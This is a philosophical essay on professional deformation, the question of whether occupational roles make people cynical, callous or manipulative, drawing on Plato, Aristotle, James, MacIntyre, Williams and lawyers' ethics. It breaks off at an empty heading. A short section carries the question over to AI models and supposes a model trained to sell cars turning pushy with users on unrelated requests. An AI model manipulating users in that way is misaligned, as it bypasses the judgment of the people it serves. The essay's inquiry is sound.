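# Professional Deformation: Whether Roles Make People, and AI Models, Cynical, Callous or Manipulative

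## What professional deformation means

Professional deformation is a lasting distortion of outlook or character that comes from practising an occupation. A familiar example is the police officer who, after twenty years of interviewing suspects, questions dinner guests the same way, asking where they were earlier, who they were with and why they left their last job. The officer means no harm and may not notice the habit, though the guests do. It made the officer a better detective because some suspects really were lying, but it makes the officer a poor host to guests who have done nothing wrong.

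People tell similar stories about doctors who are no longer moved by their patients' pain and salespeople who cannot stop selling. Some of these stories are only jokes about shop talk, but the serious claim behind them is that doing a job well for years can make a person morally worse. A *role-induced vice*, if such vices exist, is a morally bad disposition that a role instils and that a person shows outside the situations that call for it.

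The phrase has a milder meaning in ordinary usage. Quebec's language authority, the Office québécois de la langue française, defines *déformation professionnelle* as a state of mind or habit that leads someone to carry elements of the workplace, by reflex, into civil or private life. This is *spillover*. The definition doesn't specify whether what carries over is bad, so it includes a proofreader who corrects a restaurant menu.

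### From a shoemaker's tooth to the official's mind

In the nineteenth century, *déformation professionnelle* was a medical phrase for a bodily deformity caused by a trade. In 1887 a physician named Morel-Lavallée described, in a French journal of skin diseases and syphilis, a shoemaker whose tooth looked like a "Hutchinson's tooth", the notched incisor that doctors took as a sign of syphilis present from birth. Morel-Lavallée attributed it to the man's trade instead. Shoemakers commonly gripped nails between their teeth. The difficulty was telling whether the work had made the mark or the man already had it when he started, and every later claim about work's effect on character runs into the same difficulty.

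It is uncertain who first used "professional deformation" to describe changes in the mind rather than the body. The usual accounts credit the Belgian sociologist Daniel Warnotte or the Russian-American sociologist Pitirim Sorokin. Those that credit Sorokin tend not to cite a source, and the Warnotte article that later sociologists cite dates from 1937. Hubert Langerock had published "Professionalism: A Study in Professional Deformation" in the *American Journal of Sociology* 22 years earlier, in 1915. Langerock may not have been the first either, since French doctors had already used the phrase for decades to describe physical changes, and someone else could easily have extended it to habits of mind.

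Two years after Langerock, Hayward (1917), in *Professionalism and Originality*, accused the professions of tyranny and cruelty as well as inertia. Hayward, a British writer on education, took most of his illustrations from medicine, law, the church and teaching. He blamed what he called "passionlessness", meaning that professionals stop caring about the health, justice or learning that their profession exists to serve. He did not want to abolish professions. He thought civilisation depended on specialists, suspected that untrained committees had an even worse record, and admitted to feeling the professional vices in himself. His evidence is thin. He drew much of it from the lives of original men and women, with some from poetry and fiction, and challenged doubters to test his propositions on a dozen more biographies of original men. But such biographies are a biased sample, because the life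 story of a reformer who earned a biography by fighting the doctors of the day will show doctors at their worst.

The American sociologist Robert Merton brought the phrase into the textbooks. In *Social Theory and Social Structure*, Merton (1957) grouped Warnotte's "professional deformation" with two American ideas, Thorstein Veblen's "trained incapacity" and John Dewey's "occupational psychosis", to explain why officials who follow the rules faithfully can be so little help to the people they serve. Trained incapacity means that a person's abilities act as blind spots. Merton borrows an example from the critic Kenneth Burke, in which chickens that have learned to run towards a bell for food also run towards it on the day the farmer means to behead them. The training was sound, but the circumstances had changed. Occupational psychosis refers to the preferences, dislikes and emphases that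 people develop from the daily demands of their work. Dewey used "psychosis" to mean a pronounced character of the mind, not an illness.

Merton argues that an office needs staff devoted to its rules if it is to run reliably. It fosters somewhat more devotion than the work requires, as an engineer designs a bridge to bear more than the expected load. Officials then become devoted to the rules themselves rather than to their purpose, and they go on applying them in cases their writers never had in mind. Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. The American authorities refused Balchen his citizenship papers because the Antarctic voyage, though on a ship under the American flag, had interrupted his five years of continuous residence.

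Merton explains the coldness of officials in a similar way. General rules sort people into categories and the office discourages personal dealings, so an unemployed man who has come for his insurance payment finds the clerk abrupt and superior. Merton's argument is about how the clerk behaves at work, and it doesn't depend on whether the clerk is also cold to neighbours.

Russian-language research still uses the term. In *Professional deformations in socionic professions* (2019), Temnova and Faiman combined in-depth interviews with a reanalysis of earlier material on occupations that involve working with people. They treat the professional as someone with a licence to depart from ordinary behaviour and thinking. The sources of deformation they list include a growing distance from clients (which they call professional "deafness"), jargon that hides meaning from outsiders, and regulation that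 conflicts with clients' interests. They add that these features are also signs of an established profession, which makes them hard to treat as symptoms. They also use the word broadly enough to include burnout and the conduct of professional associations, so a finding of "deformation" in this literature may not be about anyone's morals.

### A narrowed view and a bad character

Much of the early American writing is about attention. In *The Occupational Attitude* (1925), Bogardus argued that years of correcting children's arithmetic and spelling produce a "mistake-hunting" mind. He thought that whatever an occupation pursues becomes a value to the people in it, such as money for the businessman, converts for the missionary and votes for the politician. The businessman's concern with money then affects how he thinks about other things, often without his knowing it. In one of Bogardus's examples,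 a physician warms to a plan for paving the streets because it makes him think of sanitation, which had never occurred to the people proposing it.

That physician's work has given him a slant, but this isn't a fault, and the town may well be better off for it. Young, in *Social Psychology* (1930), quotes an attorney on why doctors and lawyers find each other trying in company. The doctor has learned gravity and silence from dealing with patients, while the lawyer talks for a living. The doctor privately thinks the lawyer is a windbag, and the lawyer puts up with the doctor's solemnity. Both have brought their manner at work to a social gathering, which doesn't make either of them a worse person.

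Unlike mistake-hunting, other examples from the same years are plainly moral. Bogardus, in *Fundamentals of Social Psychology* (1924), reports a social worker's view that having charge of people who have lost their liberty and civil rights demoralises prison wardens. Young thought that Christian ministers, whose creed teaches submissiveness, developed attitudes of superiority because they spoke for "The Truth". Both accounts are observers' impressions, unsupported by measurements.

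A rough way to tell a narrowed view from a fault of character is to ask whether telling the person what they have missed would correct it. Merton quotes the line "A way of seeing is also a way of not seeing", and other people can often point out what someone has failed to see. A physician who is told that the paving will ruin the shopkeepers on the street can take that into account. Telling a callous physician that the patient is in pain achieves nothing, because he already knows. But what people notice depends partly on what they care about, so a nurse who no longer sees that a patient is frightened may have stopped looking because she stopped caring.

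Five dispositions come up again and again in arguments about professional character, and writers often run them together.

*Cynicism* is a settled expectation that people have low motives and don't mean the ideals they profess. *Suspicion* is narrower. It is a readiness to think that a particular person is lying or hiding something. An officer can be suspicious of every stranger in a parked car and still think well of people in general. Someone can also be cynical without being suspicious, for example by assuming that all politicians are in it for themselves but not doubting what one of them says about the bus timetable.

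*Detachment* is holding back emotional involvement in order to do a task. *Callousness* is a lasting failure to respond to suffering that should move a person. A surgeon who feels nothing in particular while operating is detached if still gentle with the family an hour later, but callous if that gentleness has gone too and the surgeon does not miss it.

*Manipulativeness* is a settled readiness to influence people by bypassing their judgment, through flattery, false urgency or guilt. Knowing how to use these techniques is a skill that a fraud investigator might need. The fault is in using them on a customer who trusts you, or on your sister.

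Cynicism, callousness and manipulativeness, in these senses, are faults wherever they occur, though a low view of people might sometimes be correct. Suspicion and detachment may be faults or may be part of doing the job properly, so a study that finds officers more suspicious than other people does not by itself show that anything is wrong with them.

### What a claim of role-induced vice has to show

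The claim has four parts, and it fails if any one of them does.

1. The person changed, and the change lasted.
2. The role caused the change.
3. The change appears outside the situations that call for it.
4. The change is morally for the worse.

**Change.** William James wrote in 1890, in a passage that Young reprints, that by the age of twenty-five you can see the professional mannerism settling on a young doctor or commercial traveller. By thirty, he wrote, most people's character has "set like plaster", which he thought was on the whole a good thing. But seeing a mannerism in someone of twenty-five doesn't show that the person has changed unless somebody also observed them earlier. Cohort studies can show change because they follow the same people over years. A survey that questions recruits and veterans at the same time compares different people, and veterans' memories of their younger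 selves are weak evidence.

Even a real change in people may have a cause other than their occupation. People get older, and the times change around them. The average within an occupation can also shift without any individual changing, if the idealists resign and the cynics stay. Researchers use the term *selection* for differences that arise from who enters and who leaves an occupation. Bogardus imagined two people with the same inherited dispositions and abilities, one of whom goes into business and the other into missionary work, and who have almost nothing in common after twenty years. That is the right comparison, but he only imagined it. In life people choose their work, and the leanings behind the choice can start early. Young's files included a case of a corporation attorney's small son who already had a commercial outlook and used to invite visitors to play cards with him for money.

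Experiments deal with this by assigning people to roles at random, so that the groups differ at the start only by chance. But an afternoon in a role can show only that the role changed people, not what twenty years in it would do. A cohort study with a comparison group from another occupation lasts longer but has less control over other differences between the groups. Neither kind of study alone explains how the change happens. The usual proposed explanation is *habituation*, in which repeated acts form a disposition.

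The causal claim also does not have to hold for everyone. A tendency across many people is enough to make it true, so a detective who stays kind through a long career does not refute it. Bogardus firmly believed that occupations influence people, but he rejected the slogan that work makes the worker. He wrote that work was one factor among others, and that people could keep its biases in check by trying to see themselves as members of other occupations see them.

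Spread means that a working manner carries over into situations that don't call for it. A researcher who rides along in a patrol car or sits in on sales calls sees how people behave in the role, but the demands of the role may explain all of it. Such fieldwork is evidence about spread only if it also covers people's behavior at home, or at least in dealings that don't call for the working manner. Reports from spouses and experimental tasks unrelated to the job are also useful. Spread can occur on duty too, as when an officer treats the owner of a burgled house as a suspect.

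No measurement can settle by itself whether a change in a person is bad. A recruit's score on a cynicism questionnaire may rise because the recruit has learned how often people lie to the police, and learning something true is not a vice. It helps to know whether veterans catch more liars than recruits or just accuse more people. Even then, we have to decide what the job justifies, and the philosophical analysis of role demands mainly helps with that question. If nobody can do a certain job without misleading people, that matters a good deal when we judge the job and its habits morally. It also suggests where to look for damage, but it doesn't show that doing the job has harmed anyone's character.

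### Terms for AI models

Asking the same questions about AI requires a few technical terms. A *language model* is a program that has learned to predict how a text continues by training on a very large body of text. Assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT run on language models. A company can give a model a job, such as selling cars for a particular dealer, by writing a *system prompt*, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's first message. It can also train the model for the job. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on examples of the desired conduct, such as transcripts of successful sales calls. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces attempts, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the rewarded kind of output more likely. A system prompt's instruction is gone once the prompt is removed, but training changes the numbers inside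 the model that determine its behaviour, and the change lasts until someone trains the model again. The *default persona* is the character a model shows when no instruction assigns it another. If a model trained to sell cars turns pushy when somebody asks for help with a letter to a landlord, without mentioning cars or selling, its default persona has changed. This is the counterpart of the officer's behaviour at dinner.

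## How repeated role conduct might form character

The oldest explanation of how work could change character is that people become like what they repeatedly do. Plato and Aristotle both held some version of this view, and William James gave it a physiological basis in 1890. Plato thought that repeatedly pretending to be a bad person could be enough to change someone, while Aristotle had in mind real dealings with other people. This difference matters in deciding whether a telephone salesman's character could be changed by reading friendly lines from a script without meaning them.

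### Plato's mimics and court speakers

In Plato's *Republic* (Paul Shorey's translation, 1930), Socrates asks whether the guardians, the soldiers of his ideal city, should be good at imitating other people. He answers that from childhood they should imitate only people who are brave, sober, pious and free, "lest from the imitation they imbibe the reality".

1. To imitate people is to make your own body, speech and thought resemble theirs.
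2. Imitation that continues from youth far into life settles into habit and second nature.
3. So someone who spends years imitating cowards or abusive drunks will come to resemble them in fact.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which Plato supports only by asking his listener whether he hasn't noticed the same thing. Plato does limit the premise. The guardians must know about bad people but must not imitate them, so a fraud investigator could safely study swindlers as long as he didn't swindle anyone himself. A good man may also mimic someone worse than himself as a joke, so the danger seems to lie in serious imitation.

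Plato's other account, in the *Theaetetus* (Harold Fowler's translation, 1921), does not involve pretending. Socrates describes men who have spent their time in the Athenian courts since youth. A water-clock limits how long they can speak, and the opponent stands over them with a written statement of the case from which they may not stray. They plead before a master whose favour they need, and often someone's life depends on the result. They become shrewd and learn to flatter, but "in their souls they become small and warped". Plato traces the damage to fear. They face danger while young and cannot meet it honestly, so they turn to deceit and to repaying wrong with wrong. They also come to think themselves clever and wise, which would make the damage hard for them to notice.

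This argument is about working conditions, so it would also apply to a call-centre worker with a timer on the screen and a supervisor listening in. The philosopher in Socrates' account even applies something like it to kings, who he supposes must grow as coarse as herdsmen because they have no leisure and live behind walls.

Plato's comparison group is the philosophers, who have all the time they want but also turn out a little odd. The leading ones don't know the way to the marketplace. Thales fell into a pit while looking at the stars. People laugh at a philosopher in court, partly because he knows nothing bad about anyone and so has no insults to offer. Plato finds all this funny and rather admirable, though the next-door neighbour whom the philosopher ignores might not. Plato doesn't consider selection here. Quarrelsome and ambitious boys may have been more likely to end up in the courts.

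### Aristotle and James on habit

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that nature makes people able to acquire virtues, but that they acquire them by practice, as they learn to build by building. A stone, by contrast, can't be trained to rise, even if you throw it upwards ten thousand times. Practice can also make people bad, just as playing the lyre produces both good and bad lyre-players. Aristotle applies this to ordinary business too, writing that we become just or unjust through our transactions with other people.

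He doesn't go on to say which jobs are bad for people, but his principle yields an argument about them.

1. States of character arise from activities that resemble them.
2. An occupation makes people repeat certain activities for years.
3. Some occupations make people repeat activities that resemble those of a callous or manipulative person.
4. So these occupations tend to make people callous or manipulative, unless something else in their lives counteracts it.

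The third premise is the difficult one, because two people can do the same thing and differ completely in character. Aristotle points out that someone can write a grammatical sentence by luck or at another person's suggestion without being a grammarian. Similarly, he says, a just act makes its doer a just person only if he knows what he is doing, chooses the act for its own sake, and acts from a firm and unchangeable character. An employee following a script acts at another person's suggestion nearly all day.

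Aristotle judges people's character by what they enjoy. A man who enjoys abstaining from bodily pleasures is temperate, while one who resents it is self-indulgent. By that test, a bailiff who still hates evictions after ten years is in better moral condition than a colleague who has begun to look forward to them, even if both carry out the same number.

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James describes a learned action as a chain of movements. A beginner has to choose each movement, but with practice the sensation from one sets off the next, so the person needs only to start the chain and can attend to other things. James repeats a story, which he calls credible though perhaps untrue, about a discharged soldier carrying his dinner home. A practical joker shouted "Attention!" and the man's hands dropped to his sides, sending his mutton and potatoes into the gutter.

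The veteran's story is a clear example of spillover, but only a physical habit spills over. Most of James's evidence concerns movements, such as knitting, fencing and juggling, and he extends the law of habit from there to character. He may be right, but the analogy isn't enough to show it, because a person can stand to attention without believing or wanting anything, while cynicism consists largely of beliefs about other people.

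The age at which people take up a role may also matter. Plato's examples begin in childhood, and Aristotle says that it makes "all the difference" which habits we form from our youth, but most people start an occupation as adults. James thought that personal habits such as accent were largely fixed by twenty, but that the years from twenty to thirty were critical for intellectual and professional habits. That would put the first decade of a career in the critical period. Mark Jonas (2023) finds more room for later change in Plato than in Aristotle. On his reading, which he acknowledges is a minority view, habituation is central to Plato's thought, and people who missed good habits in their youth can still acquire them. Jonas is writing about improvement, but adults who can still acquire good habits can presumably acquire bad ones too.

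### From a repeated act to a settled character

Several steps separate doing something often from having a certain character, and a person might stop at any of them. These writers' remarks help to identify the steps, though no writer lists them. Suppose a woman takes a job deciding which claims an insurance company pays.

A claims adjuster's job has her refuse claims repeatedly, with forms to follow and a manager who corrects her when she lets a doubtful one through. William James advised anyone forming a new habit to allow no exceptions until it was secure, because each lapse undoes a lot of earlier practice. Few people can manage that by willpower, but an employer can enforce it.

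Her attention changes next. Training teaches her to spot a receipt with the wrong date or a burglary reported a week after the policy began, and to ignore other things, such as how badly a claimant needs the money. In *Social Structures and their Threats to Moral Agency*, Alasdair MacIntyre (1999) imagines an extreme case of trained inattention. Early in his career, a railway scheduler called J was told by his superiors to take no interest in what his trains carried, and he made a habit of not knowing. He still didn't know when the freight was munitions and the passengers were Jews on their way to extermination camps, and he later said sincerely that it had not been his place to know. Because J is fictional, his case shows only how such a habit could work.

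The claims handler's feelings may then change. At first a crying claimant upsets her, but she has no authority to pay, and the next call is waiting. James argues that emotions which never lead to action "get into a way of evaporating", and he gives the example of a Russian lady who weeps over the characters in a play while her coachman freezes to death outside. He was thinking of people who go to too many plays and concerts, but the claims handler has the same problem because her job doesn't let her act on her sympathy. She may also come to enjoy catching liars, especially if she gets a bonus for it.

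An insurance claims handler's reasons can change while her decisions stay the same. In her first year she refuses a claim because the policy excludes flood damage, but by her tenth she refuses the same kind of claim because she thinks people will say anything for money. Colleagues have given her that explanation many times, and it makes refusing claims easier to live with. Her suspicion has now become cynicism, since the new reason would apply just as well to people outside her work, including her own family.

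Finally, she may come to see herself, with pride, as someone nobody can fool. Her workplace rewards this with promotion and the esteem of people she respects. Unlike a rule about flood damage, a reputation for not being taken in is also useful at a family party, so she may want to keep it up there.

The steps needn't come in this order. Pride in being hard to fool could come early and lead to the other changes. A person can also develop the trained eye without any of the later changes, as good claims handlers usually seem to. There is little doubt about the early steps, since all skilled work trains action and attention. The claim that roles cause vice depends on how often the changes in feeling, reasons and self-image follow.

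### Why playing a murderer makes no one murderous

Actors look like a counterexample to the idea that repeated conduct forms character. A man who has played Macbeth two hundred times is no more likely to commit murder than he was at the first rehearsal.

Aristotle's version survives this objection fairly easily. An actor who plays a murderer practises speaking lines and pretending to stab a colleague, not murder, and this practice makes him a better or worse actor. A car salesman who tells a customer that two other buyers are interested, when there are none, has practised deceiving people. He may think of it as a performance, but the customer has not agreed to watch one and pays too much for the car.

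The Macbeth actor counts more against Plato, because Plato says that imitation itself does the damage. But the actor is still a poor test of his claim, which is about imitation that lasts from youth far into life. Most actors play a part for a few hours at a time and then take a different one. Someone who had played the same bully for thirty years would be a better test.

MacIntyre thinks it is a mistake to model social roles on stage parts. A person's life consists largely of roles such as parent, treasurer or railway scheduler, and people show what they are like in how they fill them. An undercover officer's role is somewhere between a stage part and a social role. His name and history are invented, but he makes real friends and really betrays them. On Aristotle's account, we should worry much more about the practice he gets in betraying people than about the opinions he feigns.

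A salesman could deceive customers every day and hate it. Whether he is becoming manipulative depends on whether vice has to meet the conditions Aristotle sets for virtue, which include choosing the act for its own sake. If it does, most workers are safe from becoming manipulative or callous in this way, because they act for other reasons. The salesman lies for the commission, and the claims handler refuses claims because the policy requires it.

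The condition that an act be chosen for its own sake fits vice badly. A coward runs away because he is frightened, not for the sake of cowardice, and Aristotle says that a man becomes a coward by running from everything. Nor does a callous person have to value callousness, and a manipulator only has to think the commission is a good enough reason to manipulate. Aristotle states his three conditions for virtue, and he remarks elsewhere that there are many ways to go wrong and only one to go right, which suggests that vice may require less.

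A trait does seem to need firmness to count as either a virtue or a vice. A salesman who would be relieved to stop lying once the bonus scheme ended has wronged a lot of customers, but he has not yet become manipulative. If this is right, roles can instil vices more easily than virtues. Scripting kind phrases for nurses won't make them kind, since they can say the words without caring. But if their hospital leaves them no time to care, they might eventually become indifferent.

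### Why following the rules is not enough

Bernard Williams, in *Politics and Moral Character*, gives a reason to doubt that professionals can avoid all this by treating the job as a set of rules, being hard where the rules require it and otherwise carrying on as before. He argues that politicians sometimes have to mislead people, break promises or sacrifice deserving interests to undeserving ones for worthy ends, but that there is "no disposition which just consists in getting it right every time". Deciding whether a particular lie is necessary takes judgment, which depends on patterns of feeling and reaction. In a group, it also depends on which hesitations members can voice and expect the others to hear.

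Williams concludes that only politicians who are reluctant to do disagreeable things when they are necessary have much chance of not doing them when they are unnecessary. He also thinks the reluctance is correct, because a politician who misleads someone for a good cause has still wronged that person, who may justly complain even after hearing the reasons. A job that trains people out of this reluctance to make them more efficient would therefore remove what might have stopped them from doing such things unnecessarily, and the first damage would appear at work, well before their families noticed.

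James expected emotions that never lead to action to fade. If he is right, a politician who feels reluctant to make certain deals but makes them every time will probably stop feeling reluctant. Williams's decent politician would therefore need to act on that reluctance fairly often, by refusing some of the deals on offer.

Williams is more concerned with selection. He begins from the common belief that politics selects for cynicism, and asks how recruitment, promotion and publicity might bring in people who find the nastier acts of politics disagreeable. He doesn't argue that holding office makes people cynical. But in discussing lawyers, he sees the limits of the defence that professional acts are not personal ones, since it is a personal fact about somebody that he has the profession he does.

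### The divided self

The concern so far has been that conduct learned at work will spread into the rest of life, but MacIntyre worries about people who keep the two separate. In the 1970s he took a small part in a study of decision-making in the American electric power industry. The researchers noticed by chance that executives answered substantially the same question somewhat differently depending on whether they were speaking as executives, parents or concerned citizens, and seemed unaware that they were doing so. As executives they could not seriously consider reducing total power consumption, though as citizens they could do so easily.

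MacIntyre uses the term *compartmentalization* for the division of life into areas that each have their own norms about which considerations are relevant. People who raise other considerations are laughed at or ignored. An industrial scientist may go along with the chief executive's exaggerations to investors, report data scrupulously in a journal and tell harmless lies at a party, without noticing that the ethics of deception changes from one setting to the next. MacIntyre holds that such a person lacks integrity, meaning the same character in different settings, and constancy, meaning the pursuit of the same goods over long periods.

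On MacIntyre's view, a role can damage someone's character even if their conduct in it doesn't spill over into the rest of their life. If an executive is ruthless at the office and gentle at home, the fault lies in switching between the two and in having no standpoint from which to compare them.

MacIntyre argues that people bear some responsibility for being divided between their roles, although society divided them. Even a ticket-seller has to decide whether to do the job cheerfully or sullenly, and that leads to the question of whether to go on doing it this way. It takes a peculiar self-discipline to stop thinking whenever a thought leads beyond the role, and nobody can acquire that discipline without cooperating. He also observes that divided people bring one quality to every role, a chameleon's skill in fitting in, which many people now count as a virtue.

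MacIntyre's evidence for these claims is thin. The power company finding, which MacIntyre himself calls a mild example, was incidental and concerned what people said, not what they did. In a doctoral thesis on MacIntyre's account of work, Matthew Sinnicks argues that MacIntyre overstates how far people accept the dominant definitions of success. If so, more people than MacIntyre supposes may still see their job from an outside perspective, and an executive who talks like an executive in a meeting may know what he is leaving out.

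### Whether traits stay at work

The executives' shifting answers also fit situationism, a more radical view associated with the philosophers John Doris and Maria Merritt. Situationists question whether people have broad character traits at all.

1. If someone has a broad trait such as honesty or callousness, it should show in similar conduct across many different situations.
2. Most people's conduct varies a great deal with the situation, including details that seem to have no moral importance.
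3. So most people have few broad traits. At best they have narrow ones, such as honesty about money at work.

If character traits are tied to particular situations, vices formed in a job would stay in that job. A debt collector might be merciless on the phone for thirty years and still be an ordinary father at home, because he would be merciless only on those calls. Professional deformation would then be rare, even though bad conduct at work would be common.

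One answer is that broad traits are tendencies. An honest person may lie on a given afternoon and still lie much less than other people over a year. Broad traits could therefore exist even though behavior varies from one occasion to the next, but this doesn't show that jobs produce them.

A habit can depend entirely on a cue and still appear outside the place where the person learned it, because the cue can occur elsewhere. William James's veteran had a habit tied to a single word, "Attention!", and he dropped his dinner in the street when he heard it. A detective's suspicion might be tied just as narrowly to a hesitation before an answer, but guests and teenage daughters also hesitate. Since work trains people to notice its cues, they may notice those cues in more and more places.

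Even a vice that stayed at work could matter a good deal. The debt collector's kindness to his children does not help the people he calls, and he may spend more of his waking life on those calls than with his family.

The two accounts also lead to different predictions about what happens when someone leaves the job. If conduct depends on the situation, a retired detective who no longer meets suspects should gradually stop questioning his guests. If twenty years of practice have changed what he notices and what he thinks of people, he should keep questioning his guests.

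## Lawyers and the argument from what advocacy requires

If people tend to become like what they repeatedly do, a job's written duties are one place to look for the faults it might cause. Lawyers are a favourite example because courts and bar associations have set down in detail what an advocate must do. Philosophers have inferred from those duties what kind of person could perform them throughout a career. They mostly did not interview or test lawyers, so we can learn from their arguments what advocacy demands, but not how it affects the people who do it.

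### Cross-examining a witness who is telling the truth

Suppose a man is on trial for burgling a shop. A neighbour testifies that she saw him outside it at nine in the evening, and his lawyer knows she is right because the man told him so in confidence. She is elderly and nervous, she was wearing her old glasses, and she first told the police it was half past nine. The lawyer can still ask her about the glasses, the street lamp and the half-hour discrepancy, and the jury may end up thinking she saw somebody else.

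American professional rules allow this and come close to demanding it. Markovits (2003), in *Legal Ethics from the Lawyer's Point of View*, collects the authorities. Justice Byron White wrote in 1967 that a defence lawyer who can confuse a witness, "even a truthful one", will normally do so. The American Bar Association's standards for defence lawyers allow them to cross-examine a witness they know to be truthful. Markovits reads the standards to mean that a lawyer may not decline to do so just because his conscience objects. In 1959 a federal court in Virginia treated a lawyer's failure to argue his client's case to the jury as incompetence because he had acted on his conscience. Judges normally leave such choices to the lawyer. A lawyer also may not ordinarily withdraw if that would damage the client's case.

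The rules do set limits. The defence lawyer may not call a friend of the accused to give an alibi that the lawyer knows is false, or ask the neighbour questions whose only real purpose is to embarrass her. A prosecutor also may not use cross-examination to discredit a witness he knows is telling the truth. So the defence lawyer has a duty to unsettle honest witnesses that the prosecutor in the same courtroom does not have.

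The duty rests on what philosophers call the *standard conception* of the lawyer's role. *Philosophical Legal Ethics* (Luban and Wendel, 2017) gives its usual three principles. A lawyer pursues the client's lawful interests zealously (partisanship), takes no side on whether the client's aims are morally good (neutrality), and is exempt from moral criticism for helping the client do wrong (non-accountability). The burglar's lawyer relies on non-accountability when he goes home untroubled about the neighbour.

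### Wasserstrom on indifference as a duty

Richard Wasserstrom, a philosopher and civil rights lawyer, started the modern debate with "Lawyers as Professionals: Some Moral Issues" (1975). He argued that the lawyer's role involves a "required indifference to a wide variety of ends and consequences" (quoted in Lee 2010, *Roles and Moral Irrelevance*). Other roles also narrow what a person may take into account, and few people object when parents put their own child ahead of a needier one. But the philosophy course notes for MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 25* list cases from the article where the lawyer's indifference is harder to accept. A lawyer may help a client disinherit her children because they opposed the Vietnam War, or show a rich client a tax loophole that the lawyer thinks is unjust.

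Wasserstrom accepted this indifference in criminal defence. Losing one's liberty is serious and the state has vast resources, so it makes sense to give the accused one person who will make the best case for him regardless of its merits. Wasserstrom would presumably let the burglar's lawyer question the neighbour, but he begins to have doubts when a landlord's lawyer does the same to a tenant who is telling the truth about a broken boiler.

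He also thought the system needs lawyers to take on traits such as competitiveness and ruthlessness, and he was not sure these were admirable. He thought advocates were in a worse position than doctors. *Lawyer Distinguished From Other Professionals* quotes him as saying that curing disease is good in itself, while winning every lawsuit is not. A doctor who treats a swindler doesn't have to vouch for him, but the swindler's lawyer has to try to make other people believe in his case.

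Wasserstrom cited Watergate to support the claim that these habits spread beyond legal practice. John Dean, President Nixon's counsel, had listed the people involved in the cover-up and, struck by how many were lawyers, put an asterisk beside each one. Wasserstrom called the lawyers' involvement "natural, if not unavoidable", given their legal training. Monroe Freedman, a law professor and defender of zealous advocacy, replied by asking what had corrupted everyone else on the list if legal training explained the lawyers' conduct. UMKC School of Law's *The Lawyer as Professional* reproduces the lecture in which he made this reply.

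Freedman's joke is fair. The asterisks are informative only if we know how many of the officials around Nixon were lawyers. Even if lawyers were overrepresented, selection could explain it, since ambitious people who were already willing to bend rules may have gone to law school on their way into politics.

### Postema's uninvolved spectator

Gerald Postema's "Moral Responsibility in Professional Ethics" (1980), which seems to have given the standard conception its name, is about how lawyers regard their own acts. In its central passage, quoted in Dare's *Virtue Ethics and Legal Ethics* (1998), Postema argues that the standard conception allows and even requires the lawyer to look at his work and its results as an "uninvolved spectator" would. His sensitivity to the moral costs of what he does "tends to atrophy" when it is cut off from ordinary moral experience.

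The burglar's lawyer might watch the neighbour leave the court in tears and think that the jury decided the case, or that this is how trials work. Both thoughts are true, but they leave out that he chose the question about her glasses because he could see she was ashamed of them. If he thinks this way after every trial, he may eventually stop noticing that there was anything to excuse. Bernard Williams had a similar worry about politicians who lose their reluctance to do disagreeable things, but Postema's lawyer may keep his reluctance for a long time without feeling that the acts are his.

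Postema wants to keep the lawyer's role but change it so that the lawyer can "bring his full moral sensibilities to play". He was an early critic of the suggestion, which attracted Wasserstrom for a while, that lawyers should give up most of their professional role and act on their own convictions. His alternative draws on Aristotle's idea of practical judgment, which considers the particulars of a case as well as principles. A lawyer who worked this way might still question the neighbour about her eyesight, but he would have to decide how hard to press her and whether to mention the pills she takes for her nerves, and he would regard the decision as his own.

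Postema's "tends to atrophy" is a prediction about what happens to people, based on reasoning about the role. It is plausible if moral attention fades with disuse, but lawyers have plenty of occasion to use theirs with friends and children in the evenings and on weekends.

### Markovits on lying, cheating and integrity

Many defenders of lawyers say that an adversary system protects everyone's rights better than the alternatives, and that this justifies the harm one lawyer does to one witness. Markovits thinks this argument could be entirely correct and still leave lawyers with an ethical problem.

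He separates two accusations against lawyers. The first is that they are partial, putting their clients' interests ahead of other people's. The second is that they have particular vices, because their duties require them "to lie, to cheat, and to abuse". By lying he means persuading people of versions of the facts or the law that the lawyer believes to be false. Cheating covers sharp practice, such as pressing a valid claim mainly to delay a lawsuit, and abuse covers attacks on truthful but vulnerable witnesses. He admits that these descriptions are deliberately tendentious.

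Markovits argues that the second accusation is distinct from the first, and that unfairness to the other side does not fully explain why lying for a client is wrong. He uses a thought experiment from Williams, in which a dictator offers Jim a choice between killing one of twenty prisoners himself and letting the dictator kill all twenty. If everyone's interests count equally, Jim should kill one, and even the prisoner he picks loses nothing, since she would die anyway. Yet Jim may have a good reason to refuse. If he accepts, the prisoner's death becomes his own aim, and he has to try again if his first attempt fails. Markovits concludes only that Jim would be overlooking something if he ignored this reason, not that he should refuse all things considered.

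An advocate is in a similar position. If the question about the glasses doesn't shake the neighbour, the lawyer has to think of one that will. She can answer the people she harms by showing that the whole system is fair. But she also has to live with a description of what she does all day, and anyone who argues that society needs somebody to deceive juries accepts that she deceives them.

On this view, integrity means being able to see your acts as part of a life you can endorse. Lawyers could have it only if they could honestly describe their work as the exercise of some virtue. In 2003 Markovits doubted that the profession's traditional ideals could still provide one. In a later book he proposed "negative capability", the poet Keats's term for the ability to remain in doubt without reaching for an answer. A lawyer with this virtue sets her own beliefs aside so that she can speak for the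 client, as Keats thought a poet should set aside his own identity to portray his subject.

Luban has objected that lawyers who set aside their own judgment helped cause the Enron scandal. Luban and Wendel suggest that this trait might be a virtue in a trial lawyer but a vice in an adviser, who must tell clients what the law is even when they would rather not know. After the attacks of September 2001, American government lawyers wrote secret opinions approving torture by the CIA. Luban and Wendel think these lawyers wrongly believed that their duty was to give the president and the agency what they wanted. If that belief came from the habits of advocacy, those habits spilled over from one kind of legal work into another and did far more harm than they do in a lawyer's social life. It may equally have come from fear of another attack or pressure from superiors.

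Loder (2002), in *Integrity and Epistemic Passion*, holds lawyers to a harder standard, arguing that integrity requires constant scrutiny of both ends and means and that a professional role excuses nobody. Loder also distinguishes hypocrites, who know that their public face is false, from self-deceivers, who fool themselves about what they are committed to. An advocate who knows that he doesn't believe his own argument has at least avoided self-deception, though experiments on advocates' beliefs give some reason to doubt that this lasts. Loder worries most about "ethical winter", a state in which a lawyer may break no rule but has lost the motivation to improve his character.

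### The case for the standard conception

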